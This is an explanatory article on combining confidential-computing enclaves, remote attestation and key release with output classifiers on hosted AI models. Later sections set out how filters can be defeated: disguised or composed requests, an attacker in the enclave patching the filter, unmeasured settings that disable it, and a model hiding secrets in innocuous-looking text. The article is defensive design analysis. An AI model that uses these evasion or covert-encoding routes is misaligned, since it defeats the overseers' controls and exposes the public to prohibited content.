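# Confidential computing and output filtering as combined controls on hosted AI models

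## Enclaves, attestation and output classifiers

Confidential computing runs software on someone else's machine so that the machine's operator can neither read the data nor change the program unnoticed. Output filtering checks an AI model's answers for prohibited content before the user receives them. A company that offers a model over the internet can use both, since isolation constrains the machine's operator and filtering mostly constrains users. The model runs in memory that the hardware isolates, and a second model, usually much smaller, reads and scores each answer.

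Encrypting stored data and network traffic is routine. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor ordinarily works on unencrypted data, which anyone with enough privilege on the machine can copy from memory. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), written for the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, defines the field as protecting data in use inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Engineers often call this environment an "enclave".

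### The parties to a request

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The model owner has usually trained the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so the owner wants to hide them from everyone else. The user supplies prompts and wants to hide both prompts and answers from the host and the model owner. The host, often a cloud provider, runs the machines. It has no secret of its own in the exchange but wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see theirs.

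Running a model requires the prompt and the weights together in readable form. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data while it stays encrypted, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for AI at this scale. Designers therefore have to decide where the readable copy will exist.

A system can protect the model's weights without protecting the user's data, or the reverse. If the user's encrypted connection ends at the host's own front-end server, the host can read every prompt, however well the weights are guarded. A laboratory that serves its own model from its own data centre is both owner and host. An enclave there can still prevent the laboratory from reading users' prompts, and for dangerous models Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that an owner may want to prevent even its own staff from accessing the weights.

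### What an enclave isolates

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is isolated by hardware so that the host's operating system and staff should be unable to read or alter its memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium asks for some assurance that outsiders, including system administrators and the hardware's owner, cannot view the data inside or change the data or code.

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program. A confidential virtual machine is an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so ordinary software can run in it with little change. But every flaw in that operating system is then also inside the protected boundary. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) dates the shift to confidential virtual machines to AMD's SEV-SNP in 2020 and Intel's TDX in 2021.

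*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai, describes how AMD's version works. On an ordinary cloud server, the host software that starts and schedules virtual machines, called the hypervisor, can read and write all of their memory. Under SEV-SNP, a small separate processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it directly into the memory controller, which encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The key never reaches any software on the host. When the virtual machine pauses and the hypervisor takes over, the hardware also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers.

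Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from replacing a virtual machine's memory pages. The hypervisor decides which physical memory backs each address, so it could put back an old encrypted page, or swap one page for another, without reading either. SEV-SNP adds a table of page ownership and mappings, which the processor checks on every relevant memory access. If the hypervisor substitutes a page, this check triggers a fault that the virtual machine can catch.

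Debugging tools are the other obvious way into an enclave, because they are designed to stop a program and inspect its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count disabled breakpoints, traces and counters among an enclave's basic properties. On AMD hardware, the setting that permits debugging is fixed at launch, and an outsider can see it and refuse to deal with an enclave that has it on.

The host can still switch the machine off, see when the virtual machine hands back control and how long operations take, and read any memory page that the software inside deliberately shares. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists monitoring of the memory bus among the attacks that confidential computing should address, but Asad and colleagues place devices inserted on that bus outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Researchers have shown such attacks to be practical. A user of SEV-SNP therefore still trusts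 the host not to tamper physically with the running machine, even while distrusting the software the host runs.

### Remote attestation

Isolation helps users only if they can tell it is on, since a dishonest host could run an ordinary virtual machine and claim it is an enclave. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what the enclave loaded, and an outsider checks that statement before sending data or keys. The procedure has four steps.

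**Measuring the software.** The measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the enclave, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes at all. AMD's secure processor builds it up one memory page at a time. Leaving out some bookkeeping, with *D* for the running hash, page number *i* updates it as follows:

*D*ᵢ = SHA-384( *D*ᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(contents of page *i*), address, page type, permissions )

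SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each value is computed partly from the one before it, so the final value depends on every byte loaded, where each page was placed and the order of loading.

**Signing the measurement.** Software inside the enclave requests a report and chooses 64 bytes to include in it. Those bytes usually carry a hash of a public encryption key that the enclave has just generated, a random number from the outsider, or a hash of both. The random number shows that the report isn't a replay of an old one. The key ties the report to one encrypted channel, so the host cannot show a genuine report and then route the traffic to a different machine. The secure processor signs the whole report with a key derived from secrets fused into the chip during manufacture, and AMD certifies that key.

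*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reduces an outsider's verification to three checks: the signature leads back to the manufacturer, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the random number is fresh. Asad and colleagues would also check, among other things, that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough and that AMD has not revoked the certificate. The reference value is awkward to obtain because someone has to build the same software independently and compute the expected hash. This works only if the build is reproducible to the byte, since a different timestamp in one file is enough to change the hash.

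**Releasing a key.** In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the encrypted weights are kept in ordinary storage, and a separate key service controls the decryption key. The enclave sends the service its signed report, which contains a one-time public key. The service verifies the report, encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it back. A user's software can similarly check the report and then encrypt the prompt to the enclave's public key. The key service is itself a target, because anyone who can edit its access policy can give themselves access to the weights.

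A successful attestation check identifies the software loaded into the enclave, but it doesn't show whether that software is any good. A program with a back door still has a valid measurement. The measurement also describes the software only at launch, so the report stays the same if an attacker breaks into the enclave later. RAND's guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's performance or fairness, which hardware attestation does not cover.

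A matching launch measurement also may not show which AI model or output classifier is running. In a typical SEV-SNP launch, according to Asad and colleagues, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating-system kernel with its start-up files and settings, and the processor's initial state, but not what the machine later loads from disk or over the network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's enclave program is a generic loader that can serve many models and fetches the weights after launch. A matching measurement would identify the loader, but it would identify the model or output classifier only if the measured code checks those files against a fixed hash. Designers can build such a check. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, for instance, describes an enclave that starts from a read-only file system, with measurements that extend to the software that runs the model.

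*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a Stanford prototype of a chat system whose client verifies both the processor and the GPU and compares the launch measurement with a hash that the researchers computed once and published. The demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where part of the virtual machine's code was closed-source. The researchers state that users therefore still had to trust Azure, even when these checks passed.

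### From the processor to the GPU

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory. NVIDIA has built confidential computing into its GPUs since the Hopper generation, whose main data-centre product is the H100, but has published few details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

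The GPU can provide the protection only together with a confidential virtual machine. At start-up, the GPU driver inside that virtual machine and a controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive a set of encryption keys. The GPU has no access to the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a staging buffer that the host can access. The virtual machine writes encrypted data to the buffer, and the GPU copies it out and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Answers return by the same route.

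A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the registers that control the device. When Gu and colleagues read through the H100's main register space as a hostile host might, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 fields returned values, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what they are for. The hardware also turns off its performance counters, which could otherwise leak information about the computation. NVIDIA's developer mode turns the counters back on and the protections off. An article in ACM Queue notes that this mode shows up in the GPU's attestation report.

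The GPU has its own attestation procedure, which uses a key fused into the chip and a signed list of hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings. Software in the confidential virtual machine compares the list with reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and the user can then allow the GPU to start work.

Sources conflict on whether newer GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not and that its Blackwell successor, the B100, does, though no cloud provider then offered a B100 in confidential mode for testing. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested another Blackwell GPU, the B300, and describe its memory as firewalled but unencrypted. They base this on Gu and colleagues' analysis of the H100 and on their own finding that computation inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. Timing seems weak evidence, because a dedicated encryption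 circuit might also add very little delay. Whether the memory is encrypted matters mainly against an attacker who can physically probe it, which is difficult because it is sealed inside the GPU's package.

Models too large for one GPU must pass data between GPUs. The H100's direct GPU-to-GPU link, NVLink, is unencrypted, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Blackwell systems that encrypt it. On the B300 servers that Yin and Wang tested, however, the host still manages the switches between GPUs, and customers cannot yet use attestation to verify the management software or the routing tables.

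### Output classifiers

An output classifier is a model that scores all or part of an answer for prohibited content, such as instructions for making a weapon. The score is typically a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags any answer that scores at or above a chosen threshold, such as 0.8. A rule then determines whether to release the answer, withhold it or stop it partway. The classifier and the rule together make up the output filter. Lowering the threshold catches more prohibited answers but also flags more harmless ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the classifier wrongly flags. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that gives a million harmless answers a day would flag a thousand of them. The classifier needs readable text, so in a confidential service it has to run inside an enclave or on the user's own device.

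### Three threats

The first threat is a host that reads or alters the computation. Enclaves are designed to prevent this, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the worst case, in which an attacker controls every machine and network outside the enclave. An output classifier does not protect against an eavesdropping host, but the enclave can help protect the classifier. On an ordinary server, the host could remove the classifier or raise its threshold without anyone outside noticing. Attestation can expose such changes, provided the measurement covers the classifier's code, settings and weights.

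An enclave does not stop a user from requesting prohibited content, because the request arrives through the proper channel and the enclave decrypts and protects it like any other. Isolation may also make misuse harder to spot, because the host's staff can no longer read the conversation. Preventing misuse therefore depends on the model's training to refuse and on the filter, which is only as good as its classifier's judgement of text that the user may have tried to disguise.

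The last threat is a model or compromised server that sends out secrets, such as the weights, a key or another customer's prompts. The leak starts inside the enclave, where everything is readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the enclave program do nothing with weights or prompts beyond what running the model needs, and they want the parties to audit its source code to check this. They also warn that a bug in how the program parses incoming data could let an attacker run code inside the enclave. Auditing the program does not cover the behaviour of the model it loads, and the model's answers have to leave the enclave for the service to be useful. A classifier that looks for dangerous subject matter could well pass an innocuous paragraph whose choice of words encodes a key.

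## How a request passes through an enclave and an output filter

Published designs for confidential inference describe how a prompt enters the enclave and how a reply leaves it, but they mostly leave out any check on what the reply contains. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the model's output as the user's secret throughout. Their threat sections cover flawed hardware, malware planted at suppliers, broken cryptography, bugs in the enclave program, careless key policies and compromised build machines. In each case, the harm is that an attacker reads or steals something, or gets code into the enclave to do so. Their system, working as designed, would return an answer containing instructions for a weapon. A designer who wants to add an output filter has to combine their work with other proposals.

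### One request, step by step

Take a user who asks a hosted model to summarise a contract, with the filter running in the same enclave as the model.

1. The user's app, or client, sends the enclave a random number and asks for an attestation report. It checks the report's signature, measurement and random number, and goes no further if any of them is wrong.
2. The report contains a public key that the enclave has just generated. The client uses it to agree a session key, which only the client and the enclave hold.
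3. The client encrypts the prompt with the session key and sends it to the host, which passes it to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the prompt and may run a classifier on it. Refusing a request here is cheap because the model hasn't started work.
5. The model generates its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word.
6. The output classifier scores the text, and the filter's rule releases it, withholds it or stops it partway.
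7. The enclave encrypts the released text, or a refusal notice, with the session key. The host carries it back and the client decrypts it.

Every message passes through the host, which cannot read it. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the enclave has no network connection of its own and communicates through a single predefined tunnel to programs on the host. These programs forward traffic between the enclave and the user, the key service and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The size and timing of each message are still visible on the host. If every refusal notice has the same short length, someone monitoring the host can probably guess which requests the filter blocked, unless the enclave pads its replies.

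In a variant that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the client encrypts the prompt through a key service whose policy lets only an attested enclave decrypt it. The client then doesn't have to check the attestation report itself, but the user has to trust whoever controls the policy.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post published with the joint paper, describes a design with two servers. An API server decrypts the prompt, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again. An inference server receives the encrypted tokens and passes them to a small trusted loader on a separate virtual machine, which decrypts them and sends them to the AI chip. The rest of the inference server has no access to readable data, so engineers can change it often without weakening the protection. Anthropic calls this a sketch of early work. Encrypted memory shared between a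 processor and an AI chip was not yet well established, and the company said it would meanwhile rely on its compute providers for physical security and the hypervisor, so the design still requires some of the trust in the host that an enclave is supposed to remove.

The security firm CENSUS tested the attestation procedures for Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100 and found that the core steps worked as expected. But it could not independently verify the firmware they depend on, and it noted that the signing arrangements concentrate trust in the vendors. The risk, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is that anyone who holds a chip's attestation key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce a valid report for any software without having the chip. Gloria Z wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research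 Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, and notes that it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views.

### Streaming

Chat services usually display text while the model is still writing. This complicates step 6, because a classifier can't judge a whole answer until the model finishes it.

A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 12 seconds to write a 600-token answer. If the enclave holds the answer until the classifier has scored all of it, no flagged text leaves, but the user sees nothing for those 12 seconds. If the enclave instead sends each token as soon as the model writes it, the user barely waits, but the objectionable text may already be on the user's machine by the time the classifier flags it.

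A designer can compromise by always holding back the latest *k* tokens. If the model writes *r* tokens a second, the first words appear after about *k*/*r* seconds plus the classifier's running time. If the classifier flags the output when the model has written *t* tokens, the user already has the first *t* − *k*. In the example, holding back 100 tokens adds a two-second delay. If the score crosses the threshold at token 400, the user has already received the first 300 tokens. Those could be harmless background or most of a recipe whose purpose became clear only near the end.

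Nobody can take back text once the enclave has encrypted it for the user and the host has delivered it. The client could erase the text from the screen when a stop notice arrives, but a determined user can run a client that keeps it. There is more reason to hold the output back when it is a command for another program, since that program may act on the command before the classifier has finished. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not discuss streaming, so their design leaves open whether to stream output or hold it until the classifier finishes.

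### Where to put the filter

Which machine runs the filter affects who can read the answers, who can remove the filter, and how much damage an attacker can do by running code inside the model's enclave.

| Place of the filter | Who can read the answer | Who can remove the filter | What a compromised model server could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's enclave | The enclave's software and the user | Whoever builds the enclave software, if clients and the key service accept the new measurement | Weights, prompts, answers, the user's session key and the filter itself |
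| In a separate attested enclave | The software in both enclaves and the user | Whoever builds either enclave's software, on the same condition | Weights, prompts and unfiltered answers, but not the filter's memory |
| Outside, in plain text | Also the operator of the filter's machine and anyone who breaks into it | That operator, without changing any enclave's measurement | Weights, prompts and unfiltered answers, and the filter only after a second break-in |

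Putting the model and the output filter in one enclave is simplest. There is only one measurement to check, and the answer never crosses the host's network to be decrypted by another machine. But an attacker inside the enclave can patch the filter in memory or encrypt an unfiltered answer directly for the user, and the launch measurement won't reveal either.

Running the filter in a separate enclave keeps its memory out of the attacker's reach, but this is useful only if the keys are arranged carefully. The filter's enclave should hold the session key for replies. The model's enclave should check the filter enclave's attestation before encrypting each answer for it, and should have no way to send anything directly to the user. If the host drops the traffic between the two enclaves, the system fails safely because the user gets no answer.

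Even this arrangement assumes that the host does not cooperate with the attacker. The host operates the tunnel out of the model's enclave, so a compromised model server could write readable secrets into it and a dishonest host could collect them without the traffic passing through the filter. Restricting the tunnel itself would help more than filtering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against overly long lists of outside services that an enclave may contact, and Anthropic mentions limits on outgoing bandwidth as a possible later addition to the trusted loader. A bandwidth limit doesn't depend on judging content, and it protects model weights well because they are enormous, but it does little to protect a short key or a customer's prompt.

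Gloria Z suggests checking inputs in two stages. Classifiers in the attested pipeline would check every input, and flagged data would go to another private inference system that makes the moderation decision under its own privacy rules. Outputs could be checked the same way, with a small, fast classifier beside the model and a slower judge in a second enclave. Gloria Z reports no test of this design.

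A filter outside any enclave is the easiest to run because staff can update it in minutes, read what it flagged and investigate a suspicious account. It suits a service in which the user's encrypted connection already ends at the host's front-end server and the enclave protects only the weights. An outside filter could also run on the user's own device, which preserves privacy but lets the user remove the filter.

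### Releasing the weights only to software with the filter

Attestation by itself lets a client check whether the expected filter is present. A user who wants prohibited content has no reason to check, or to stop using the service if the check fails. The model owner needs a control that works even when the user or host is uncooperative, and the key that decrypts the weights can serve as one.

The owner builds an enclave image that includes the filter, computes its expected measurement and puts that value on the key service's list of approved measurements. In simplified form, with *m* for the measurement and *A* for the approved list:

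*m* = hash( loader, filter code, hash of classifier weights, threshold, release rule )

The key service releases the key only if *m* is in *A*.

The service also makes the usual attestation checks on the processor and the GPU. If someone raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, *m* changes and the service does not release the key. The formula uses a hash of the classifier's weights because the weights may load after launch. If they do, the measured code has to check them against that hash.

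NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, a blueprint for vendors and customers, that uses this key-release process for software in general. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process for a version of the architecture that runs containers inside confidential virtual machines. Software in the enclave collects evidence about the processor, the GPU, the guest system, the workload and its runtime policy. A verifier compares the evidence with registered reference values, and the key service refuses the key if, for example, the guest measurement, the runtime policy or the GPU's state is not approved.

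NVIDIA doesn't mention an output filter in this flow, and it explicitly excludes guardrails, the industry's term for filters and similar controls, from the scope of its version for whole confidential virtual machines. The mechanism permits tying the key to a filter, but NVIDIA has not claimed this as a feature. Anthropic comes closest to proposing the link, suggesting that a future loader might require a safety classifier's signature before it runs inference. The classifier would presumably judge the prompt, since the model would not have written anything yet. An output filter would need a second signature, after the model writes its response and before the user receives it.

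If the filter ran in a separate enclave, the key service could require evidence from both enclaves before releasing the weights. Alternatively, it could approve only model software whose measured code encrypts answers exclusively for an attested filter. The second option leaves the key service unchanged but requires the model's software to check the filter's attestation.

#### What the measurement can miss

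A key tied to a measurement protects only what the measurement covers. Gloria Z lists feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments as unmeasured settings that can change what software does, and reports that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI design. For example, if the enclave reads its filter's threshold from an unmeasured variable, an operator can set the threshold to 1.1. Scores never exceed 1, so the filter flags nothing, yet the measurement sent to the key service still matches the approved one.

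Including a program in the image also doesn't guarantee that the program runs. An image might contain the right classifier and a route for "internal testing" that skips it. Someone has to read the code to rule this out, and then confirm that the finished image came from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if any one party controls the build, the others can't be sure that it did. They prefer a build that each party can reproduce and compare. If that isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or rely on an image that a third party has built and vouched for.

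Updates cause a different problem, because each new version of the classifier has a new measurement, and the owner must both approve it and withdraw the old one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attacks in which someone brings back a retired enclave with a known flaw and uses it to obtain the weights. An attacker could use an older, weaker filter the same way if its measurement stayed on the approved list.

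In Anthropic's sketch, the loader accepts any program that the company's secure build server has signed after several engineers have reviewed the code. The loader's measurement stays the same when the programs change, which is convenient for a filter that needs frequent updates. However, an attacker who can get a program signed could remove the filter without changing the measurement.

#### Who controls the key service

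Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. A service in the model owner's account with the cloud provider is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over that account, or the provider itself, may be able to bypass the release policy. A service on the owner's own machine removes the cloud provider's access, but the owner has to build and secure it. A service inside the enclave generates the key there, and the key never leaves. This is harder to engineer because some enclaves based on virtual machines have no persistent storage and no reliable private source of randomness.

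They recommend logging each use of the key, wherever the key service runs. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

None of this stops the host from starting a second virtual machine with no filter. Gloria Z calls this a gaping hole in plans to verify AI agreements between countries, since each enclave can attest only to itself. Tying the decryption key to the filter prevents the second machine from decrypting the protected weights, but that machine can still run some other model. Nor does it help if the owner is the one evading the rules, because the owner may have an unencrypted copy. Gloria Z roughly estimates that an operator who hid 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a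 treaty that MIRI has proposed.

### A model on the customer's own machines

Key release matters most when the user and the host are the same party. NVIDIA designed its reference architecture for this arrangement, in which a model vendor ships encrypted weights to a company that wants to process sensitive data in a place it controls. The vendor keeps the weights secret from the company, and the company decides which data enters, where answers go and what the logs contain. The vendor sees neither inputs nor outputs, so it cannot run a filter on its own servers or notice misuse in its records.

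A chemicals company that runs such a model might find that the filter keeps blocking its researchers' legitimate questions about toxic compounds, and an administrator might decide to remove the filter.

The vendor's image includes the filter, and the key service has approved the image's measurement. Normally, the virtual machine starts, proves what it loaded, receives the key and serves answers. If the administrator deletes the filter from the disk image and restarts the machine, the new measurement doesn't match any on the approved list, so the key service withholds the key. The weights remain encrypted on the company's disks, and the company can't run the model.

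A typical AMD launch measurement does not cover the disk, so this result depends on extending the check to the disk image. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires this. The virtual machine should receive no key if its disk image, virtual firmware, kernel image, number or type of virtual processors, or launch policy differs from the approved build.

The administrator might instead let the approved machine start and obtain the key, and then try to get in. NVIDIA's tests also cover attempts to log in remotely, attach a debugger or dump the machine's memory. Each attempt should either fail or follow an emergency procedure that exposes neither the model nor the key. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code, side channels (indirect leaks through effects such as timing) and physical attack among the threats the design does not protect against.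 The lack of protection against physical attack is serious here because the chemicals company owns the building, employs the guards and can take as long as it likes. A cloud provider's customers can at least hope that guards and cameras keep intruders away from the servers.

If the vendor later finds a fault in the filter, it can disable the key. NVIDIA expects that decryption will then fail when the machine boots or the service starts. A machine that already holds the key would presumably keep running the old filter until someone restarts it, so to withdraw the filter quickly, the vendor would need a way to force restarts or require regular key renewal.

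The customer also takes a risk, because the vendor supplies the image and a malicious image could copy the customer's data. NVIDIA states that the architecture does not prevent this either. The customer can limit the damage by restricting which outside addresses the virtual machine may contact. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually rely on signed software, measured builds and agreed network and logging rules without inspecting all of each other's code. It accepts that sensitive deployments may need source review or an outside audit. A filter strengthens the case for review because it reads everything the customer's staff receive.

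It is less clear how much of this NVIDIA has tested. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* reports validating one version, with attestation and key services from the security company Fortanix, on Dell servers with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs each. The tests in Appendix E state expected results. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, for the container version, likewise states that a modified guest image "must fail closed", and directs the deployer to confirm that the results were kept. The documents give no outcomes for the negative tests, and none of the tests involves a filter. The design should produce the refusal in the chemicals example, which follows from well-understood cryptography, but NVIDIA has not published a trial of it.

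### RAND's conditions for the highest security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels according to the attackers that the defences should withstand. Security Levels 4 and 5, or SL4 and SL5, concern attackers from leading hacking institutions up to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the report as strongly recommending confidential computing at these levels, when it is available, on three conditions:

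- The enclave includes protection against physical attacks.
- A key generated and stored confidentially inside the enclave encrypts the weights.
- The owner specifies the enclave's code in advance, has it audited and signs it. The audit should establish that the code does not leak the weights and uses them only as the AI work requires.

For SL5 the report also recommends employing experts who look for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights, including the enclave technology.

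Neither design satisfies the first condition alone, because NVIDIA's architecture does not protect against physical attack and Anthropic's sketch leaves that protection to the compute provider. The second condition effectively requires the key service to run inside the enclave, which is the most difficult of the three arrangements. In NVIDIA's Fortanix version, a separate service stores or wraps the key, so a deployment would have to show that this service also meets the condition.

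The three conditions concern theft of the weights, so a system could meet all of them and still answer every dangerous question. The third condition would still help with output filtering, because an auditor who already reads the enclave's code could also check that every answer passes through the filter.

Later work on SL5 goes well beyond enclaves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard for AI data centres, meant to plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites with strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. The RAND researchers believe such a site could be built today with proven technology, but they acknowledge limited connectivity and fixed software as constraints.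 Fixed software would suit a filter badly if its classifier needs retraining whenever users find a new disguise.

### What each layer stops

The table assumes that the measurement covers the filter and that the key service releases the weights only to software that includes the filter. "Stops" describes what the designs are meant to do.

| Threat | Enclave, attestation and key release | Output filter |
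|---|---|---|
| The host reads prompts or answers | Stops it, apart from message sizes, timing, side channels and physical attack | No effect |
| Someone copies the weights from disk | The copy stays encrypted | No effect |
| The host or customer removes the filter or raises its threshold | The client sees a changed measurement, and the key service refuses the key | No effect |
| A user asks for prohibited content | No effect | Stops what the classifier recognises |
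| A user disguises the request or the answer | No effect | Depends on the classifier's skill |
| An attacker takes over the running model server | The launch measurement does not reveal it | In the same enclave, the attacker can disable it; in a separate one, it still checks answers meant for the user |
| The model hides a secret in harmless-looking text | No effect | Likely to miss it |
| The owner ships a poor filter | Identifies the version without judging it | Fails |
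| The host starts a second machine without a filter | Denies it the protected weights | No effect |
| The host switches the service off | No effect | No effect |

The enclave and the output filter rarely stop the same threat. When both matter, such as when someone tries to remove the filter, the enclave keeps the filter in place so it can continue to check the model's output.

A service can provide stronger evidence than a launch measurement by signing a record of each decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, an April 2026 proposal for public funding agencies, describes a record that links a hash of the submission to the measurement of the model and its scoring rules, and to the output. A filtered service could sign a similar record of each answer's hash, the classifier's version and score, and the decision. An auditor could then confirm that a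 particular filter ran on a particular answer, provided that nobody had taken over the enclave. The proposal states that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision", and the same limit applies to a classifier, which could give an answer a signed score of 0.1 when it deserved 0.9.

For this reason it is wrong to multiply the two failure rates, as one might for two independent guards who each inspect every answer. Call *d* the chance that someone has disabled the filter when a prohibited answer comes along, and *q* the share of prohibited answers that a working filter misses. If a disabled filter lets everything through, the chance that the answer gets out is:

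*d* + (1 − *d*) × *q*

If, for illustration, *d* is 1% and *q* is 5%, the result is about 6%. Two independent inspections with those miss rates would let through 0.05%. A perfect enclave would reduce *d* to zero but leave 5%, and only a better classifier could reduce that further.

The enclave may still affect *q* indirectly. It can hide the classifier's weights, which should make the classifier's weaknesses harder to find. On a customer's own machines, however, the same privacy lets a user try many disguises without the vendor seeing them.

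## What theory says an output filter can guarantee

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The operating system can stop the service from reading anything the customer did not give it. But the service may still send the customer's data to the service's owner, and the customer would probably never know. Confining the service means ensuring that it can pass information only to the customer who called it.

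Lampson sorted leaks by channel. Storage channels are files and other records that the service can write and an outsider can read. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load that the service puts on the machine. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to produce, such as the customer's bill. Shmatikov calls these "declared outputs" in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. The service's owner needs a copy of the bill, so the service can leak the customer's data to the owner by encoding it in the amount. Restricting the bill's format cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

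A hosted model's answer is also a legitimate channel, and it can carry far more hidden information than a bill because each choice between two equally good words can encode one bit. Lampson did not worry about what the service returned to the customer, because the customer already owned the data. With a hosted model, the secret may be the weights, a key or another customer's prompt, and the user who receives the answer may be the person who should not have that secret.

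To prevent leaks through legitimate channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the service sends through them. This works for a bill, since the vendor can publish its prices and the customer can compute the total. It does not work for a model's answer, because a customer who could compute the answer would not need the model. Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless applies better to models. A server that keeps nothing from one request to the next, and keeps simultaneous requests apart, cannot put one customer's prompt into another's answer. The rule does not protect the weights, which must be present for every request.

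### Judging an answer by its meaning

Lampson's problem is about secrets, whereas most output filters are meant to block text that is too dangerous to give even to the person who asked for it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines this task with a set *P* of permissible texts. The filter returns an answer *x* unchanged if *x* is in *P*, and otherwise returns a text that is, such as a refusal. The paper calls the censorship syntactic if *P* depends only on visible features, such as the absence of certain words, which are easy to check. It calls the censorship semantic if *P* depends on what the text means, and gives three arguments that a filter cannot enforce this kind reliably.

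The undecidability argument applies to answers that are programs. A filter might have to block programs that behave as malware and pass the rest. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a given class, unless the class contains all behaviours or none. Running a program may never settle the question, because it may do something new after any number of steps.

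The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not technically apply to real computers, which have a finite amount. They point to virus detection as a sign that the practical problem is hard anyway. The theorem rules out only a filter that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. A filter could still reject every program that it can't prove safe, but it would also reject a great many useful ones.

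The argument from transformed text does not need unlimited memory. It has three assumptions:

- The model can follow a user's instructions to rewrite its answer with any reversible transformation *g*.
- The user may know how to reverse *g*, and the filter has no way to tell which transformations the user knows.
- A prohibited text stays prohibited after the transformation if the recipient can reverse it. In symbols, if *x* is not in *P*, then *g*(*x*) is not in *P* either.

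Glukhov and colleagues prove from these assumptions that *P* must contain every possible answer or none. If a filter permits some texts and prohibits others, someone could pair equal numbers of each, so that a weather report, say, stands for a recipe for a poison. The pairing is a reversible transformation, so any permitted text could encode a prohibited one, and by the third assumption the filter should have prohibited it too.

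This proof counts a text as a coded message if any possible code could make it one. A working filter would estimate how likely it is that a weather report encodes a recipe. A user could hardly have a codebook that matches the report to the recipe without already having the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would usually need a transformation that can be used without knowing the answer beforehand. They also note that the models of 2023 often made mistakes when applying complicated transformations, although code tools could remove this obstacle. Such mistakes have probably become less of an obstacle as models have improved.

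The strict result covers only filters that read the answer but not the prompt. A filter that reads both may find the instruction to disguise the answer. But the prompt could contain a program whose effect is hard to predict without running it, which brings back the undecidability problem.

Composition is a harder problem, because it would defeat even a filter that judged every answer perfectly. A user asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and then assembles them into a prohibited whole. Glukhov and colleagues credit a very similar idea to Isaac Asimov, in whose fiction several robots each perform an apparently innocent act and together poison a human. The argument assumes that the user knows how the parts fit together and which innocent requests will produce them, and that the filter judges each answer without seeing the others.

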